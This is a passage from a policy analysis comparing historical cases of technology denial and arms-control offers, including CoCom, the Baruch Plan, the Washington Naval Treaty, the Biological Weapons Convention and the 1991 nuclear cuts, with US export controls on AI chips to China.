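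American aims are just as contested. In the debate *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), Marc Trachtenberg argues that Roosevelt used the conflict with Japan to bring the United States into the war against Germany. Dan Reiter replies that the oil policy was meant to deter Japan. Mulder describes the question as unsettled in an interview with the Hoover Institution. If Trachtenberg is right, the oil cutoff is poor evidence that denial fails to keep the peace, because Roosevelt was not using it for that purpose.

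### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952, and membership eventually reached 17. The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses, such as advanced computers. The early lists even included typewriters, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish members that ignored its decisions. At first the United States could press its allies to comply because they needed American aid, but this leverage weakened as their economies recovered.

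The allies disagreed about how much trade to give up. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that members had applied to China since the Korean War. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan backed down within five months. American exporters also complained about the controls. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the system, objects that about 40 percent of US industrial exports needed a licence, while allied governments set looser limits and foreign companies made many of the same goods.

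Soviet agencies drew up lists of the Western technology they wanted. Between 1976 and 1980 they met more than 3,500 of their requirements for hardware and documents, and about 70 percent of the items were under export controls. The figures come from the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by American scientific advisers who had access to classified intelligence. Spies obtained some of the material, and companies sold some of it illegally. Other goods went legally to a buyer in a country outside CoCom, who then sent them east. By 1990 the Soviet Union relied mainly on these diversions and on legal purchases. For example, it could buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea.

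Companies that violated export controls often faced light penalties. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes a California company that exported more than $800,000 of data-processing equipment to Poland and other controlled countries in 1974. Its president pleaded guilty and received a $10,000 fine and a five-year export ban.

#### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

One violation did produce a strong American reaction. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union several milling machines that could cut complex shapes along nine axes. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The Soviet navy used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines much harder for the United States to track.

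Accounts conflict on how the sale came to light. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* reports one version, in which an employee of a trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. In both versions, the damage was done before the sale was discovered. In 1988 Congress passed a law barring companies convicted of similar sales from the American market for two to five years.

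A few machines did so much harm because each could make many propellers. But a developer needs thousands of AI chips to train an advanced model, so a handful of smuggled chips would achieve little. Chipmaking tools are more like the Toshiba machines, because each can make many chips.

#### How much of the lag CoCom caused

In 1990 the Soviet Union was at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies, according to the National Academies. The United States led in 15 of 20 fields with military uses, up from 13 in 1986. The gap in computing had been similar two decades earlier. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, seven or eight years behind the originals.

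Those figures are an upper limit on CoCom's effect, because Soviet industry had trouble spreading and applying even the technology it obtained and would probably have lagged without any controls. Historians also dispute whether the Soviet bloc saved years of work by copying IBM or kept itself permanently a generation behind by abandoning its own designs. In 1987 another National Academies panel with access to intelligence reports concluded that it was too early to assess the latest changes to the controls. Despite its general lag, the Soviet Union fielded many effective weapons because it gave military production priority over almost everything else.

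CoCom never offered the Soviet Union clear conditions for ending the controls. Members relaxed them for China in the 1980s, when Washington valued China as a counterweight to Moscow, and dissolved the committee in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. While the controls were in force, Washington and Moscow still signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and the INF Treaty in 1987, the year the Toshiba scandal became public. This is the best historical evidence that a country can deny a rival technology and agree to mutual restraint with it at the same time, although the treaties limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers.

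### Nuclear secrecy between allies

The McMahon Act of August 1946 prohibited American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped develop the first bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that cooperation would continue after the war, but most members of Congress did not know of this. At the time, the United States was also proposing international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan.

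A small group of British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Its scientists could draw on what they had learned at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. American secrecy did not hold back the Soviet Union for long either. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949 with help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos.

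Continued American help would surely have saved Britain some time, but nobody can say how much. It is also unclear whether Britain would still have built its own bomb if that help had continued. Its ministers wanted influence in Washington and doubted that the United States would always defend Britain, and these motives did not depend on the McMahon Act. But in 1949 the two governments discussed a joint programme that would have concentrated production in the United States and given Britain some of the bombs. They dropped the idea after British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. Ministers might have accepted this arrangement if Washington had offered it in 1946, before Britain had built its own reactors.

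Congress relaxed the act in 1958, restoring Britain's access to American nuclear knowledge. By then, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb developed without that access, and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

#### The Soviet withdrawal from China

The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme before cutting it off. In October 1957 it promised China a sample bomb and technical data, and it later sent equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote that they would not send the bomb, citing talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. They had also grown wary of Mao, who had shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, risking war with the United States. In the summer of 1960 Moscow recalled more than a thousand advisers from projects across China.

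Chinese leaders code-named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant, and despite a famine that had killed tens of millions of people, China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after the letter. It tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

Chinese accounts traditionally stress self-reliance, while many foreign historians emphasise the Soviet equipment and training that arrived before 1960. The two views are compatible. Soviet help probably brought China's first nuclear test forward, and its withdrawal probably delayed the test, but the size of each effect is unknown. The cutoff came too late to stop the programme, and it caused lasting resentment. Moscow also failed to bring China into the partial test ban that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in 1963.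 China denounced the treaty and went on to test.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty counts only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

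India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common export rules. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The two superpowers worked together to withhold nuclear technology from other states while competing with each other.

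Pakistan, which also stayed outside the treaty, began its weapons programme in 1972. France agreed to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. It could probably have built a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998. Iraq, a member of the treaty, also bought ordinary industrial equipment for a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. The suppliers then extended their rules to goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

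In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may account for only part of the difference, because countries that did not want a bomb gave up little by signing it. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, hard to end their weapons programmes.

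Some critics object to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear help because reactors and training give a country some of what it needs for a bomb, as India showed. But the offer also gave many governments a reason to accept inspectors, which CoCom and the McMahon Act never did. Inspectors did not detect Iraq's weapons program in time, although they made it harder for most members to divert material from declared plants.

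The disarmament promise has been the treaty's weakest part. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than they were in the 1980s, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and many other members regard this as a broken promise. Suppliers have also weakened the reward for joining. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities, although India had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

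### What separates the cases

The cases differ in how many suppliers took part, what the target could use instead, how quickly the harm occurred, and whether the target knew how to end the denial.

| Target | Suppliers | Substitutes | Speed of harm | Known way to end the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | One dominant supplier, joined by two others | Oil fields it could seize | Months | Yes, but it included leaving China |
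| Soviet Union under CoCom | Up to 17 countries | Copied and smuggled goods, later Asian products | Years | No |
| Britain after 1946 | One | Its own wartime scientists | Years | No |
| China after 1959 | One | Soviet equipment already delivered and its own scientists | Weeks for projects that lost advisers, years for the bomb | No clear terms |
| States outside the NPT | Seven at first, now 48 | Domestic industry and the black market | Years | Usually, by joining the treaty |

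Denying technology to a rival was easier to start when the rival had only one supplier, but that did not make the denial last. Britain and China each lost their only source of help and tested a nuclear bomb less than six and a half years later, because they already had trained scientists. Oil is different because a country burns it and has to buy more. AI chips fall between these cases, because a follower's existing chips keep working for years but it falls behind as the leader installs newer ones.

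Japan differed from the other targets most in how quickly the harm would come. Japanese officials could name the month when their oil would run out, and no other government faced a date after which its armed forces would be unable to move. Chip controls look more like CoCom than the oil cutoff in this respect. But a government that expects superintelligence within a few years might think that even a modest lag leaves it little time to act.

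Japan could also hope to get oil by conquest, since captured wells can resume production after repairs. A captured chip factory would soon stop without foreign tools, parts and engineers, so seizing one would add little to a follower's own supply, although destroying it would hurt the leader.

Clear terms helped only when the target could accept them. The NPT required most countries to give up a weapon they did not yet have, whereas Hull asked Japan to abandon territory for which it had already lost about 180,000 soldiers. If the same holds for AI, a follower will find limits easier to accept before it has built the systems they cover. But Britain in 1958 and India in 2008 gained access to nuclear technology after they had built weapons, which may encourage a follower to catch up first and negotiate later.

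### How far the cases can be trusted

Five targets are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially when other things varied too. Japan suffered the fastest harm, but it was already fighting a large war, and its opponent had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States both had good reason to avoid war whatever CoCom did. Britain was an American ally throughout and never considered attacking its former supplier.

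The choice of cases also favours famous failures, because a threat that works quickly leaves historians little to write about. The League of Nations threatened Yugoslavia with sanctions in 1921 and Greece in 1925, and both backed down. In the Hoover Institution interview, Mulder recalls that US oil sanctions in the summer of 1940 kept Franco's Spain out of the war. A year later the United States cut off oil to Japan, and war followed. Either case alone would give a misleading picture of whether oil cutoffs cause or prevent wars.

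Nobody can tell how long the delay lasted in any of these cases, because nobody can observe the Soviet computer industry without CoCom or the Chinese bomb project with uninterrupted Soviet help. In the nuclear cases, every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work and roughly what it would do. Nobody yet knows this about superintelligence, so a leader and a follower may disagree about what is being withheld as well as how long the follower can do without it.

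## Historical cases of offered and negotiated restraint

In the summer of 1946, while Congress was making it a crime to share nuclear information with any other country, American diplomats were offering to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused. Rivals accepted American offers to limit battleships in 1921 and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Between those years, the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly broke it, and the United States declined to join a Soviet halt in nuclear testing.

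### The Baruch Plan

A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, designed the American offer in early 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer guided its technical work. The consultants proposed that an international authority take over uranium mining and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. They rejected the obvious alternative of letting each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection. Most of the steps in producing nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. They would also need to be numerous and intrusive, and the consultants expected Americans to resent them as much as anyone.

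President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but insisted on fixed punishments, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 14 June 1946, in *The Baruch Plan*, he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that no country should be able to veto these punishments. He worried that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving the Security Council little time to debate.

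The plan would take effect in stages, for which Baruch gave no dates. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control, and then take over the dangerous plants. The United States would release information as each stage required it. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over everything it knew about producing atomic energy only once the controls and punishments were working.

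American officials had a military reason for this order. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued that giving up the nuclear monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

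Soviet leaders would have had to open their mines and factories to foreigners and give up their own bomb project while the United States was still making bombs. They would then have had to trust a commission full of American allies to decide when the controls were good enough. Even if the United States kept its promise, its scientists would still know how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists might not.

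#### The Soviet counter-offer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with disarmament before policing. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported home that evening that his draft treaty would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and require members to destroy their stocks within three months of signing. A committee would work out policing and sanctions. The United States would therefore have given up all its atomic bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report, records Gromyko's argument that no country or group of countries could keep the atomic secret indefinitely.

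Gromyko objected to inspection as an attack on national sovereignty. Soviet leaders also had a practical reason to keep foreigners out. War had devastated the country, and it helped them in diplomacy that the West did not know how weak the country was. Inspectors looking for uranium would have discovered this weakness as well as the bomb project. Coe and Vaynman describe this drawback of transparency.

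The Soviet Union softened its position slightly under pressure. According to documents from Stalin's files summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Foreign Minister Molotov asked to add "special inspection bodies" to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed within two days. Soviet diplomats later accepted periodic visits to declared plants. They still refused permanent inspectors and offered almost nothing on how to search for hidden plants, although such searches mattered most for detecting a breakout.

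The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan's lessons, finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. That support was not enough in this case, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor six days before the vote.

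#### Could a better offer have worked?

Some of Truman's colleagues thought the United States was undermining its offer. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, listed what other countries could see, including a $13 billion military budget, continued bomb production and the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll that July. He urged a treaty with a definite sequence of events. Truman dismissed him that September after he criticised American policy in public. A year earlier Henry Stimson, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, had warned of a secret and "rather desperate" arms race. He proposed approaching Moscow directly and offering to stop work on the bomb if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

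Stopping production would have been a convincing signal, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Baruch's plan, by contrast, required the country to give up very little until the final stages. But evidence from the Soviet side suggests that no offer would have succeeded. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even a halt in bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

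Gromyko's memory is not proof, and Stalin never had to respond to an American sacrifice. Still, Stalin would probably have taken any concession and continued building. In that case, Stimson's offer would have exposed Stalin's intentions, and the United States would have lost a few months' production.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new fleets of battleships. On 12 November 1921 delegates gathered in Washington for what they expected to be a ceremonial first day. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes instead proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and specified what each navy should scrap. The Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66 ships and almost 1.9 million tons. Under his proposal, the United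 States would keep 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10.

The United States offered to scrap 30 of its ships. Fifteen were old, and the other 15 were new, with $330 million already spent on them. Some of the new ships were 60 to 80 percent complete, according to The Spectator (1921). Hughes asked the other naval powers for similar sacrifices. In the address published in Harding and Hughes' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that no navy should have to make them alone and that each navy's share should depend on its existing strength.

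#### How Japan came to accept 60 percent

Hughes's principle gave Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japanese admirals wanted 70 percent because they believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as theirs. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong at 70 percent, just below that threshold, and 1.67 times as strong at 60 percent.

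American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if pressed, so Hughes did not raise his offer. In return, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, although the United States could then finish two more ships and Britain could build two. Japan also got an agreement that the three powers would not build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. These included the American territories of Guam and the Philippines, which the United States would have needed in a war close to Japan.

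The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy each received 175,000. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the limits would also reduce the threat from the American fleet. The navy was taking about a third of Japan's government budget. An online reference article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, estimates that Japan had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 percent of its economic output. If these figures are roughly right, Japan could not have kept its fleet at 60 percent of the American one in an unlimited race.

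Katō's chief naval aide also recognised that American industry could build far more ships. But he expected a war and concluded that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. American industrial strength could therefore be a reason either to accept the limit or to resist it, depending on whether one thought war was avoidable.

#### Why nobody needed inspectors

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, includes the treaty text, which names every capital ship that each navy could keep. Few shipyards could build a capital ship, and foreign naval attachés could hardly miss one under construction. Scrapping was also visible, because a navy had to make each condemned ship unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect, which included removing its guns and ammunition. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it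 up or convert it into a target.

It was easier to count ships than to verify their tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit and declared lower figures. After the treaty ended, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind rope matting, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size. It displaced more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty limit had been 35,000. Large data centres are similarly easier to find than to measure.

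#### What the leader gave up

Britain still had the largest fleet in 1921, but the United States was on course to overtake it and had much more money to spend. By halting construction, the United States gave up the prospect of clear superiority. This was a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships and might never have let the navy finish them. But Japan could not count on Congress to block them, and it could watch American workers cut up hulls that had already cost millions of dollars. The promise about Pacific bases probably mattered more to Japan, since it made an American attack harder regardless of fleet size.

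#### Japan's exit

The three main naval powers stopped racing to build battleships for almost 15 years. They competed instead in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, further limited cruisers and extended the halt on new battleships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

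The 1930 London Naval Treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted it over the objections of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him that November. Officers who had always resented the 5:3 ratio gained control of naval policy. Japan demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain. They refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

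Japan did badly in the naval race that followed. Before Pearl Harbor, its planners expected the ratio of Japanese to American tonnage to fall by 1944 to half what the treaty had guaranteed for capital ships. Better verification would not have saved the treaty, because Japan left openly. The treaty lasted while men like Katō controlled naval policy and collapsed after Japan had conquered Manchuria and begun to see a Pacific war as likely. Japan's two years' notice gave the other parties time to prepare. An AI agreement could use the same notice period only if both sides could wait that long to respond.

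### Nixon's renunciation and the Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He did not make this conditional on any Soviet response. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The United States had finished destroying its stocks by 1973.

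Nixon's advisers thought the United States would lose very little by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Further American research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Because the United States had the strongest conventional and nuclear forces, it stood to gain if nobody developed biological weapons.

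Moscow had insisted that any treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate agreement on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. Western governments accepted the lack of inspections partly because Moscow opposed them, and partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

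The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years of signing, its leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

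The Soviet programme was already decades old, so Nixon's announcement did not cause Soviet cheating, but it failed to convince the people who ran that programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their own work. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, has argued that the United States may have encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, American intelligence weakened the president's signal.

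In Kydd's terms, Nixon's decision was weak evidence of good faith because a government seeking military superiority could have made the same decision. It was also safe for the same reason. The United States lost little when the Soviet Union cheated, and most other countries never built such weapons. An AI leader could likewise give up a dangerous application that it considered useless, but it should not expect its rival to consider the application useless too, since Soviet planners evidently thought biological weapons were worth having.

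Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States had begun the move towards the convention by giving up its own weapons, but in 2001 it rejected the draft inspection rules, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

### The Soviet test moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The offer closely matched Osgood's method for reducing tension. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, to almost 19 months in total.

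The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause, while the United States still had to test new warheads and check that old ones worked. It also doubted that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect small explosions, especially if engineers muffled them in large underground caverns. Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, which might have improved verification but would not have stopped testing.

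Gorbachev tried to answer the objection about verification. In 1986 he allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although the group had no authority to enforce anything. The Reagan administration still did not join the moratorium. The United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

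The Soviet nuclear test moratorium was meaningful evidence of sincerity because Soviet weapon designers lost a year and a half of tests. It failed because Reagan's officials wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped. Better evidence of sincerity could not have changed that preference, which fits a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock rather than a stag hunt.

Gorbachev gained something from his moratorium on nuclear testing. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site, and the two governments then agreed on ways to verify an older treaty that limited the size of tests. It is hard to tell how much the moratorium contributed, because relations were improving for many other reasons.

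### The nuclear cuts of 1991

President George H. W. Bush made the next large unilateral offer on 27 September 1991. He announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. The navy would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bombers would come off alert, and so would the missiles that a recent treaty had marked for elimination. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer.

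Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate the same kinds of ground weapons, remove similar weapons from ships and take his own bombers off alert. He went further than Bush by announcing another one-year halt in nuclear testing. This time Congress responded, with an American moratorium in 1992, and neither the United States nor Russia has carried out a nuclear test explosion since.

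Neither president proposed inspections. By the middle of 1992 the United States had brought home the weapons it promised to withdraw, and Soviet short-range weapons had been moved from the other republics to Russia. Nobody outside Russia could confirm how many it then destroyed. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 differed by thousands, so there was no reliable starting figure. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some of the ground weapons it promised to eliminate.

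Both sides had good reasons to act quickly. A coup had nearly removed Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Neither government wanted to lose track of the thousands of small nuclear weapons in republics that might soon be independent, and a treaty would have taken years. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. Colin Powell, the top American military officer, already considered nuclear artillery more trouble than it was worth.

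This makes 1991 a weaker success for unilateral restraint than it first appears. Bush gave a weakening and increasingly friendly government a chance to do what it already had reason to do, rather than having to persuade a hostile rival to give up something valuable. But speed mattered, and Gorbachev could match Bush's offer within days because it was public and specified weapons and numbers.

### Comparing the offers

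| Case | Could the rival see cheating? | Military value of what was on offer | Relative strength | Early cost to the side making the offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only with inspectors in the country | Very high | American monopoly | Low | No agreement |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Yes for numbers, less well for size | High | US and Britain roughly equal, Japan well behind | High | Lasted until Japan left in 1936 |
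| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | No | Low in American eyes, higher in Soviet ones | US stronger overall | Low | Treaty signed, Soviet Union cheated |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | Large tests yes, small ones disputed | Moderate | Rough nuclear parity | Moderate | US did not join |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | Withdrawals partly, destruction no | Low by then | Nuclear parity, but the Soviet Union was collapsing | Moderate | Soviet Union largely matched them |

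It helped the naval treaty of 1922 that cheating was easy to see. The cuts of 1991 went ahead without inspections because cheating would have gained little. A few hidden nuclear artillery shells would not have threatened the United States, whereas a hidden bomb factory in 1946, when the Baruch Plan was proposed, would have changed the balance of power. Breaking limits on the most advanced AI could bring large gains and would be only partly visible, which puts those limits between the naval treaty and the Baruch Plan. They would need much better verification than the agreements of 1922 or 1991.

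The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of assuming that a rival shares one's own view of a weapon's value. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections because they thought biological weapons were nearly useless, but the Soviet Union spent the next two decades improving them.

Offering an early sacrifice also seems to help persuade a rival to accept restraint, though two successes and one failure are too few to prove it. Hughes and Bush both named specific ships or weapons that they would give up early, while Baruch left the American sacrifice until the end. Gorbachev's moratorium shows that a sacrifice is not enough if the other government values the activity itself. Before offering one, a leader would need some evidence that distrust is the rival's main reason for refusing restraint.

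### Whether a rival has to catch up first

The Cold War seems to show that great powers accept restraint only once they are roughly equal. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bomb, then signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, when its missile force had caught up with the American one. If this were a general rule, a leader in AI could not expect an agreement until it had lost its lead, and chip controls would only delay it.

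Unequal states have also agreed to limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the American limit when its economy was perhaps a fifth the size. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted permanent nuclear inferiority, although many were protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Equality does not guarantee an agreement either. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to nuclear parity when Reagan refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing.

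Japan and the Soviet Union faced different offers. The naval treaty left Japan with a modern fleet and a larger share of the total than it could have kept by racing. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had built a bomb, and Soviet leaders expected to succeed in building one. A follower can therefore have good reason to accept second place if it keeps something valuable and expects to fall further behind without a deal. Denial could create that expectation, as American industrial strength did for Katō, but controls that the follower expects to overcome would have the opposite effect.

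Unequal terms may still shorten an agreement's life. The 5:3 ratio became a symbol of humiliation in Japanese politics, and the officers who hated it eventually prevailed. Gan's model adds a different reason, which is that a follower with a smaller share has more incentive to cheat. The evidence supports a weaker version of the rule, that a rival can accept restraint before it catches up, but that keeping it to the agreement becomes harder as it grows stronger or more ambitious.

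How long a leading state expects its lead to last also affects its willingness to offer restraint. In 1945 Bush and James Conant, another scientific adviser, thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, guessed 20. Bush and Conant were right. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to offer an early sacrifice, while those who believed Bush and Conant could see that the monopoly would soon have no bargaining value. Stimson thought the date mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union would cooperate once it had the bomb.

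The United States and China both have advanced chips and capable models, so their position today is closer to that of the naval powers in 1921 than to the American monopoly of 1946. But if one of them built a superintelligence first, the other would face an offer like Baruch's, from a rival that already had the decisive technology and wanted to keep it until the controls were working.

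## What has been measured about the chip controls on China since 2022

Analysts can study the chip controls on China more closely than historians can study CoCom, because the analysts are counting chips while the controls are in force. They work from customs records, company accounts, criminal indictments and teardowns of Chinese hardware. They can estimate fairly well how much less computing power China has than the United States, but it is harder to say how much of that gap the controls caused.

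### Four years of rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China any AI chip that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories without permission. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought almost 240,000 A800s and H800s in the year they were legal.

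New rules in October 2023 ended those sales by setting much stricter limits on calculating speed. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rules also covered more types of chipmaking machine and extended the machine controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. From that November, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips they meant to install in a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this requirement as still fully in force. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's calculating power but fast memory, making it much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

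In December 2024 BIS restricted more chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the rule would have regulated how many chips a country could import, where they could go and how their owners had to secure them. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

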